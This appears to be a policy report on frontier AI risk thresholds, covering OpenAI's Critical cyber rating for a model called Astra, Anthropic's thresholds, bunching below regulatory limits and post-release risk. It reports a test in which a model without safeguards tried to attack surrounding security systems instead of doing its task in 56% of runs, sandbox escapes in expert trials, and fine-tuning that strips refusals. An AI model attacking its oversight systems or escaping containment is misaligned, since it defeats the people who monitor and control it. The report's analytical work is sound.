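OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity was precautionary. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High without establishing that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks with each launch since then.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra before confirming the model's capability level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

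The evidence came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These results match the threshold's wording much more closely than results from a quiz about hacking would.

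OpenAI released Astra two days later with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company also reported two tests of its safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of runs.

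It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. It paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and held back its largest run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The instruction could mean stopping all work on the model, which OpenAI did not do, or stopping only the work that lacked adequate safeguards, which it largely did while still deciding what counted as adequate. OpenAI could also argue that the instruction did not apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September, when it announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

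Anthropic, by contrast, placed Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, at CB-1 but not at the stricter CB-2. A CB-2 assessment has to compare a model with some of the world's leading specialists, who are few and hard to recruit as testers, so evidence for ruling out CB-2 is likely to be indirect. But this rating has smaller consequences than Astra's, because under Anthropic's own plan CB-2 would mostly extend existing protections to more uses, whereas a Critical rating at OpenAI is supposed to stop development.

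On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for automated research, mainly because of what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic "observes or expects". Playtech's Romanian article *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* likewise describes the decision as a reassessment of future risk, not a sign that a model can already improve itself.

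There is a good argument for acting on a forecast here, because by the time benchmark scores show that the pace of progress has doubled, the research behind those scores is already over. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a test result. METR, which read the full version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Some of the forecasts behind the November decision are confidential, so the public cannot repeat even METR's calculation.

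Unlike any integrity level, this threshold measures the pace of a whole company's research, which depends on its staff, its chips and all its models. A buyer can therefore learn little from it about how dangerous one particular model is.

### How the method compares with hazard analysis

The policies use the same kinds of information as a hazard analysis, but they seldom express exposure or tolerable risk in numbers.

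| Input | How the developers' policies treat it |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A described route from the model's ability to a severe harm |
| Severity | Often stated, for example as thousands of deaths |
| Exposure | Mostly described in words, such as many users having access |
| Avoidance or control | Refusals, filters, monitoring and security, some of them measured |
| Tolerable risk | Phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" or "significantly more likely" |

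Exposure does influence some decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that risk. An engineer would want to know the size of each group and how often its members might attempt an attack.

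Tolerable risk levels are even harder to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend across many situations, is "very unlikely", and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it occurred. If these phrases mean 1% and 60%, the chance that such misalignment occurs and the company fails to prevent a catastrophe is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is about 1 in 44. Both readings seem fair, but the resulting risks differ by more than a factor of five. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

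Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by its *marginal risk*, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already cause. If it does, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report. The chemical company that accepted one rupture in 100,000 years could not use this argument, because a dangerous plant nearby would not make its own vessel any safer.

Another difference is who does the checking. In all three policies, the developer writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results. OpenAI's internal advisory group makes recommendations, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on a risk report. Level A aviation software, by contrast, requires independent checks for nearly half its objectives.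 A developer that sets its own threshold can also stay below it more easily by running weak tests or rewriting it.

Developers have some good reasons for doing the work themselves. They have the model first and know it best, and a test for weapons knowledge can be dangerous in the wrong hands. They have also begun to involve outsiders. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model above its research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. It is unclear whether the November decision triggers this rule, because the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold and Anthropic based its decision on models it has yet to build.

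Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases. This brings the work closer to aerospace practice, where engineers gather evidence throughout development, though the reviewers OpenAI names are still its own advisory group and board committee. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who can block a model's training as well as its release.

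### Stating the threshold as a risk

If tolerable risk is the missing input, a developer could state it directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood of a given harm. One example is a limit on how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because people care about a capability only for the harm it might lead to.

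An invented example shows how such a limit would work. Suppose ten people a year would try to use a model for a biological attack, 1% of them would get past its safeguards, and the model's help would raise their chance of success by two percentage points:

extra attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × increase in their chance of success

= 10 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.002

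This is one extra attack in 500 years. If society would tolerate only one in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year, the share of people who get past the safeguards may be at most 0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.02) = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Testers would then have a target, as they do for the shutdown in the chemical plant. OpenAI's announcement about Astra gives a refusal rate of 91.5% but no minimum acceptable rate.

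One obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. If each of the three could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from one extra attack in 500,000 years to two a year, and the tolerable limit falls within that range. Plant operators have decades of records of how often the pressure rises, but AI developers have very few biological attacks to learn from, and none of the older ones involved a capable AI model. A developer under commercial pressure could also pick the convenient end of each range and present the result as science.

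Koessler and her co-authors accept this reply for now. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about a particular model. *Risk Tiers*, a paper by Caputo, Campos and colleagues, came out of a 2025 expert meeting in Oxford and also bases its categories on expected harm. The EU Code combines the two approaches by requiring tiers based on capability and letting developers add estimates of risk.

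Even a poor estimate can be useful if the developer publishes the numbers behind it. In the example, a critic who thinks a hundred people a year would try can put that number into the formula and find that the safeguards must be ten times better. Critics can't correct a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" in this way. Testing cannot determine how many extra attacks a society should accept, and Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set that limit.

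## Do developers stay below thresholds to avoid stricter duties?

When duties jump at a threshold, two nearly identical models can require very different amounts of work, so a developer whose model would land just above the threshold has a reason to shrink it. The training run of 24 trillion tokens described earlier exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by less than 1%. Its developer could get below it by dropping 2% of the training text. Under Google DeepMind's scaling law, this would raise the model's loss by only about 0.02%.

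The further above a threshold a developer wants to train, the less reason it has to stay below it. A developer that wants ten times the threshold would have to forgo nine tenths of its training compute, which is a lot to give up to avoid some tests and reports. If developers do avoid thresholds, the signs should therefore appear among models that would otherwise have ended up slightly above them. Economists call an excess of cases just on the lenient side of a threshold *bunching*, and they have measured it in fields with many more cases than AI has.

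### How economists measure bunching

Nobody can observe how many cases there would have been near a threshold without the rule, so researchers estimate the number from the cases further away. They:

1. count the cases in narrow bands of size, such as firms with 48, 49 and 50 employees;
2. fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold;
3. extend the curve across the threshold to find how many cases to expect in each band;
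4. subtract the expected number from the actual one, and look for a gap just above the threshold, where the extra cases should have come from;
5. repeat the exercise where there should be no effect, for example at a round number with no legal meaning.

If the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees and researchers find 160, the excess is 60. The size of the excess also indicates how much the duties cost, because firms will do more to avoid expensive duties than cheap ones.

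### French firms with 49 employees

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report on every worker to the labour ministry, and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, including about 200,000 manufacturers.

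The number of firms normally falls steadily as size increases. France has unusually many firms just below 50 employees, and the number drops sharply at 50. The steady decline resumes at about 59 employees, but with fewer firms at each size than the earlier trend would predict. Garicano and colleagues infer from these deviations that the duties starting at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimate the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures leave out benefits such as public healthcare savings from fewer accidents at work.

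Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. A year later, 12% of them had the same number of employees, compared with 4% of firms with 47. Firms just below the threshold were unusually productive for their size, presumably because some of them would otherwise have grown.

However, the firms may be larger than they report. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated each firm's size from individual workers' social security records. The peak at 49 and the permanent drop after it both disappeared. They conclude that a large share of employers manipulate the size they declare. IPP, a French policy research institute, explains that the legal headcount is hard to calculate and not public, and that misreporting it appears to cost little.

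Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting mattered much, because employers who lie risk heavy fines and prison. They also tried a second set of employment records, in which the drop was less clear but the estimated cost was similar. Still, the work of Askenazy and colleagues seems a serious challenge to the 2.3% estimate, which depends largely on the permanent drop. The government could make the duties less abrupt if firms are refusing to grow, but it needs to check the headcount if they are growing and hiding it.

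AI regulators face the same uncertainty because they also rely on declared figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have not set up an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. A cluster of models just below 10^25 could therefore contain models that really are below the threshold, models whose developers left some compute out of the count, or both.

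### American banks at $10 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties, such as annual stress tests, on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties on those above $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) used about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks from 2001 to 2019. They found an excess of banks just below both thresholds after the law passed. They found no excess at these thresholds before the law, or at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no rule changed, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the pattern.

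Their model relates the cost of the duties to how far banks will shrink:

cost as a share of profit ≈ 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here *d* is the difference between the natural logarithm of the threshold and that of the size preferred by a bank that is indifferent between shrinking and complying. The estimated cost at $10 billion is 0.41% of profit. This gives a *d* of about 0.093, so banks that would have grown to as much as $11 billion stay at $10 billion. Some banks therefore give up about 9% of their size to avoid losing 0.41% of their profit. This is worthwhile because a bank near its most profitable size earns very little on its last few loans, so giving them up barely reduces its profit.

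*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly. Alvero and colleagues found much less bunching at the old thresholds after Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018.

The method also helps check complaints about regulation. Alvero and colleagues estimate substantial costs, about $4 million a year for a bank with $50 billion in assets, but banks' own estimates are usually much larger. If AI developers said that a threshold imposed ruinous costs, but few of them took steps to stay below it, regulators would have reason to doubt them.

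The method is much weaker when there are fewer cases. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, reported anecdotes about banks staying just below the higher thresholds. But only a few banks were near those thresholds, and the blog found no systematic evidence either way.

### What the AI data can show

This problem is worse for AI. Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that are probably below it. The list doesn't establish whether models bunch just below the threshold.

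When few models are expected just below a threshold, chance alone can produce a large excess there. If seven models would normally fall in that window, researchers would need to find at least 13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level, because chance produces 12 or more about 5.3% of the time. Even if avoidance raised the expected number by half, to 10.5, researchers would find 13 or more only about a quarter of the time. With 700 cases expected, as in a large set of firms, an excess of about 6% would be enough.

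Uncertain compute figures also make it harder to detect clustering below a threshold. Many developers no longer disclose training compute, and Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could easily appear anywhere between 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, so models clustered just below the threshold would appear spread out on both sides of it. Garicano and colleagues show that a typical error of about 65% in the employment figures would make the French effect almost impossible to see in a chart, and Epoch's errors are larger.

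Choosing a normal year for comparison is also difficult. Alvero and colleagues could look at the same banks at the same thresholds before the law, but few models had reached 10^25 when negotiators agreed on the AI Act in 2023, and the largest training runs have since grown about fivefold a year. A cluster of models near the threshold might therefore only mean that many developers could afford runs of that size at the same time.

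The largest American developers probably have little reason to stay just below the EU threshold, because the largest known training run used 50 times the threshold amount of compute. Mid-sized developers such as Mistral have more reason to, but Epoch lists two Mistral models above 10^25 FLOP. This is weak evidence against avoidance, since the duties for such models started only in August 2025, after nearly all the models on Epoch's list had come out.

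A regulator with access to developers' records could run another test, based on the French data. Firms held at 49 employees were more productive than expected for their size. Models held just below 10^25 FLOP should likewise be unusually capable for their compute, because their developers would have looked for other ways to improve them.

### Four ways to get more from less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four such ways in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which covers the AI Act and the American executive order that has since been revoked. The thresholds in the table are the ones they propose for the EU.

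| Route | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Stops below the threshold, then trains the finished model further | The extra training may go uncounted | Count fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an older one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Apply the duties whenever the older model is above the threshold, or use 10^24 for the new one |
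| Expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues | 20–76% less | Use 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| More computation at use | Lets the model reason longer or make many attempts | About 100 times less, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it |

**Fine-tuning.** Pistillo and Villalobos derive the 15% figure from a 2% fall in loss, which they take as the smallest improvement that testers can reliably detect. A published scaling law implies that this fall takes 14.4% more training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1%, so the rule would not affect most small companies. But it would create a new threshold. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with 14% more, and reach a total of 1.03 × 10^26 without the fine-tuning counting toward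 an American limit of 10^26. The AI Act handles this case better because its recitals include fine-tuning in the total.

**Model reuse.** The most familiar version is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. The tenfold saving is at the upper end of the evidence. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched the others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. That would still bring a run of 2 × 10^25 operations below the EU threshold.

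Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never launches it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. Considering the large model's compute as well would close this route, but only if the regulator knows that model exists. Setting a lower threshold for every reused model instead would catch more harmless ones. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a team of six developed one distilled model, so a rule meant for a few large companies could reach very small ones.

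**Expansion** builds a larger model from a part that has already been trained. Estimates of the compute this saves range from 22% for one language model to 76% for an image model. They come from separate experiments, many of them on small, older models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure such savings. It is unclear how well the estimates apply to models a million times larger.

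**More computation at use.** Extra computation at use can replace even more training in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer may replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Under the proposed remedy, a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 1,000 times the normal computation per answer would count as a 10^26 model. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari notes that the EU and American thresholds do not address this kind of computation.

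Using more computation per answer on a smaller model is probably the least attractive way to avoid the law. A developer pays for training once but pays for computation on every answer. If a normal answer costs a tenth of a cent, one that takes 1,000 times the computation costs a dollar, and ten million of them cost $10 million. A company with many customers would do better to train a larger model and accept the duties. The approach suits someone who needs only a few very good answers, who could be an attacker. Enforcement would be hard because regulators would have to watch how people use hundreds of smaller models.

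Pistillo and Villalobos show what developers could do, but give no example of a developer doing it to escape a law. All four techniques have ordinary commercial uses. Distillation produces models that are cheaper to run, and longer reasoning sells well because it gives better answers. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be some evidence that developers are avoiding duties, since developers who only want to save money should produce models of many sizes.

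The developer's motive hardly matters for safety, though. A capable model below 10^25 may go without outside scrutiny whether its developer was avoiding the rules or just being efficient, so penalties for evasion would solve only part of the problem.

### Optimistic ratings in safety engineering

Staying below a threshold is harmful only when it lowers the rating without reducing the hazard. Engineers are allowed to lower an integrity level, and usually should if they do it by reducing the risk. For example, using a steering motor that drivers can easily overpower lowers the function's rating from ASIL D to ASIL B and makes the car safer.

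A steering fault in the highest class for severity, exposure and controllability is rated ASIL D. If the team decides that the dangerous situation is only moderately common, the rating falls to C. If it also decides that most drivers would cope, the rating falls to B. Each decision may look defensible in a review, even though the car hasn't changed. In the chemical plant, assuming that pressure rises dangerously every 20 years instead of every two would lower the shutdown from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

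A team can also split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B components and claim that they are independent, even though both read the same sensor. The team then saves the cost of ASIL D work on each component, and the false claim may do no visible harm until the sensor fails.

Safety engineering has some protection against this. The convention is to choose the more cautious rating when in doubt, and a team that departs from the German car industry's catalogue of exposure classes has to explain why. Assessors could also use the economists' method. If a regulator collected 1,000 calculations from chemical plants and found many that permitted one failure in 950 demands but few that permitted one in 1,050, it should suspect that engineers had adjusted their assumptions to stay in SIL 2.

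### Weak tests and movable thresholds

A capability threshold is easier to stay below than a compute threshold because test results depend on how hard the testers try. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, a developer that stops after 20 attempts will probably miss the ability, while one that runs 300 will probably find it. A developer that misses it can truthfully report that the model failed every time, and blame the small number of attempts on a tight release schedule.

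Testers can also weaken *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, by withholding tools that an attacker would have, testing an early version of the model, or leaving its safety training in place so that it refuses the task. A low score then shows little about what the model could do for a determined user. Outsiders can spot such choices only if the developer reports the number of attempts, the tools and the version along with the score.

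Some recent decisions suggest that developers don't always choose the lower tier, even when it would serve their immediate interest. OpenAI gave a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold. But these are the cases most likely to become public, because when a weak test misses an ability, the developer has nothing to report.

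A developer can also move the threshold or weaken what it triggers. Anthropic, for example, removed its fixed safety margin and loosened its commitment to delay models. It gave reasons for both changes, and some are good. The first draft of a threshold for a new technology is bound to contain mistakes, and developers often discover them only when a model comes close to the threshold.

Outsiders find it hard to tell honest correction from avoidance, but timing helps. A policy change that the developer publishes before testing a model, and that could make the duties either stricter or lighter, deserves more trust than one that appears after a worrying result and lets the model through. A simple safeguard would be to judge each model by the policy in force when its training began, unless the newer policy is stricter.

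### How regulators could reduce the incentive

If duties rose gradually, a developer would gain very little by stopping just below any one point. American banking is a partial test of this, because regulators split banks' duties into more steps in 2019. The Cleveland Fed (2026) found that banks then bunched just below two of the new thresholds, $100 billion and $250 billion, although several banks grew past them.

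Alvero and colleagues' formula suggests that adding more steps would only partly solve the problem of bunching below thresholds. If regulators divided the cost at $10 billion into four equal steps at different sizes, a bank would give up at most about 4.5% of its size to stay below one of them, instead of 9%. But banks could then bunch below four thresholds instead of one. Only duties that increase gradually with size remove the jump altogether, and some duties can't be made gradual. A regulator could require more days of outside testing as training compute rises, but a developer either reports a serious incident or does not.

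The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that most American bank thresholds use asset size, sometimes combined with other measures. How easily developers can avoid stricter duties depends on how the law combines such measures. If exceeding *any* of several limits, such as compute, test scores or number of users, triggers the duties, a developer has to keep its model below all of them, but if the model must exceed *every* limit, staying below one is enough. California's heaviest duties require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, which protects small companies but also lets developers avoid the duties by staying below either limit.

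**Powers to designate.** Developers gain less from staying just below a threshold if the regulator can move individual models into the stricter class, as the Commission can under the AI Act. But banking suggests that this power may go unused. Petrou writes in *Why Scoring is Better Than Tailoring* that American regulators kept the right to change a bank's category but in practice relied almost entirely on size, even when risks were evident at some mid-sized banks before the 2023 crisis. Petrou is a critic of the rules, so this is one side of the argument. Still, the AI Office's evaluation unit is small and may also find it easier to go by the threshold.

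**Periodic revision.** A threshold needs updating as training methods improve, and Ansari points out that the AI Act has no automatic formula for this. Revision keeps the threshold near the models it is meant to cover, but duties still jump at the threshold. A predictable schedule could even encourage developers to wait. A company that knew the threshold would rise in January might postpone a large training run planned for November. Regulators could remove most of the reason to wait by applying the higher threshold to existing models too, so a model trained in November would be free of the stricter duties in January.

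Audits work well against false declarations but poorly against developers that actually train smaller models. Cloud companies' billing records can help, but according to Ansari they cover one company at a time and leave out developers that own their chips. Meters built into the chips would fill that gap, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

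For capability tests, outsiders need enough access and time to try harder than the developer did. They should also test some models that developers place below a threshold, since a weak test could wrongly put a model there. If a dozen models a year finished between half the compute threshold and the threshold itself, a regulator could pick three at random and have independent experts test them thoroughly. Developers would not know the regulator's choices in advance, so keeping a model just below the threshold would no longer guarantee that it escapes scrutiny. The regulator would also learn whether such models are more dangerous than their compute suggests.

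## How does a model's risk level change after release?

A developer grades a model at one point in time, but people may use it for years afterwards, and its risk can rise during that time. Users may learn to get more from the same weights, somebody may alter the weights, or the way the model is deployed may change, for example if it gains new tools or many more users.

### Getting more from the same weights

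Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the technique ÷ training compute of the improved model

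For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations does as well with a web browser as a model trained with 10^25 operations does without one, the gain from the browser is 5. Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
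| Teaching it to use a web browser | Above 13 on one test of factual questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Teaching it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a trained checker choose one | Above 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

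Anyone who can type a prompt can use the first technique. The others require some extra training of the model, but far less than building a new one.

The individual figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose writers may have picked tests that made their techniques look good. Some estimates are hard to believe, such as a gain of 1,700 on a mathematics test. A high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. Many gains are narrow, so a calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but not its knowledge of viruses.

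The survey is also old. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so users gain less by adding them later. Tests on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, suggest that some simpler techniques had already stopped helping much. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers had several copies of the larger model answer biology questions independently and took the most common answer, which did not improve its scores. In cybersecurity, they had the model propose several next steps at each stage and choose the best, which helped only slightly.

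Repeated attempts could still help an attacker, but how much depends on where the attacker uses the model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. This number is uncertain because they extrapolated it from a curve fitted to fewer attempts. They think a well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws offline, but that hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

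These results don't rule out larger gains from techniques nobody has thought of yet. Ord's point about the computation used to run a model also applies, since customers can buy more of it as prices fall. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound.

### Altering the weights

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, add new abilities, or do both at once. OpenAI tested for both effects before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify them, because an attacker may not use the version the developer released.

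Wallace and colleagues easily removed the model's safeguards with further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and they report that this kind of training can leave general ability intact. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

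Adding dangerous abilities was harder. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both areas.

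| Area | Extra training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Biology tasks, with a web browser | One point better than o3 on one of four internal tests and worse on the rest; similar to o3 on average in outside tests |
| Cybersecurity | 264 hacking exercises, with a terminal and a web browser | Slightly better than before on professional exercises, but within the margin of error and still below o3 |

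In simulated networks that required chaining several steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from problems such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking skill. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results.

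OpenAI's internal advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and the company went ahead with the release. The tests are useful evidence about that model, but OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the tests covered only the methods the researchers tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and a small set of training tasks. They also acknowledge that adding back biology documents filtered out of the original training data might have improved the model's performance further.

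The result may not hold for newer models. OpenAI has since treated one newer model as High in cybersecurity and confirmed another as Critical. An open model with similar abilities would be much more dangerous to begin with, and an attacker might only need to remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

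Distillation can also pass abilities to models that the original developer does not control. In one example from the 2023 survey, researchers trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues report that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT in many areas and estimate that it took about a tenth as much training compute. If the developer of the larger model later finds a dangerous ability and adds a filter, the filter will not affect a smaller model already trained on the larger one's answers.

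### Changes around the model

A safety function can need a higher safety integrity level (SIL) even if the function itself doesn't change. For example, the shutdown in the chemical plant can need a higher SIL if dangerous rises in pressure become more frequent. Changes in a model's surroundings can likewise change its risk.

**New tools.** Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. In cybersecurity, the browser hardly helped. The fine-tuned model did not try to use it on 74% of the exercises, and it found useful information on only 4%. A model that gets a new tool therefore needs testing on the particular tasks the tool might make dangerous.

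A model's risk can rise after release because more people use it. If ten times as many people try to misuse it and nothing else changes, the expected number of successful attacks also rises tenfold. Risk can also rise when more people use the model honestly. A triage model can harm far more patients when a thousand hospitals rely on it than when ten do, and testing the model again would not reveal the increase.

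Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open models from other developers and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do, which strengthens their conclusion.

However, such comparisons can let the accepted level of risk rise with each release. If each new open model may score up to three points higher than the best existing one, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points without any single release seeming important. Wallace and colleagues recognize this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

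Changes in a model's surroundings can also lower its risk. When software companies fix the flaws a model can exploit, it becomes less useful to attackers, and better defences against disease would limit the damage from a biological attack. A developer might then be justified in relaxing some safeguards, but only while those defences remain in place.

### How engineers control changes

Functional safety standards treat a change as a reason to repeat part of the original work. Before a change goes into service, engineers typically:

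1. describe the change and the reason for it;
2. carry out an *impact analysis*, tracing which hazards, requirements, components and tests it could affect;
3. go back to the earliest stage affected and repeat the work from there;
4. rerun other tests to check that nothing else has broken;
5. update the records and get approval for the new version.

To make the valve on the pressure vessel open at 2.8 bar instead of 2.6, engineers would change a single number in the software. In the impact analysis, they would still have to determine whether the vessel can withstand the higher pressure, whether two seconds is still fast enough, and which tests used the old figure. A change to the colour of the operator's display might need only a few tests, provided the display cannot affect the valve.

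A new use requires an impact analysis even if the component stays the same. When a company moves the controller to another vessel, the hazards, the demand rate and the other layers of protection may all differ. The engineers can reuse evidence that still applies, but they need to derive the required integrity level again. The analysis is worthwhile because changes after commissioning were a common cause of the control system incidents in the British study.

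The AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explains that a *substantial modification* is a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change calls for a new conformity assessment. A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning and assessing changes in advance. For example, a triage tool could keep learning from each hospital's patients within the limits its provider had assessed.

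This is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no intended purpose to compare with the new one. Impact analysis is also much harder. Engineers can often show that a change to a car's radio cannot affect the brakes, but fine-tuning may adjust every weight in a model, and nobody can trace which abilities depend on which weights. Even a small change could therefore require a full set of new tests.

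Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no current technique for calculating the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. Such a technique would let the developer assess the full range of possible changes before release.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier in principle becomes a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's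 training compute, fixed thresholds apply instead.

| Original model | Limit if its training compute is known | Limit if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of the original training compute | About 3.3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25 |
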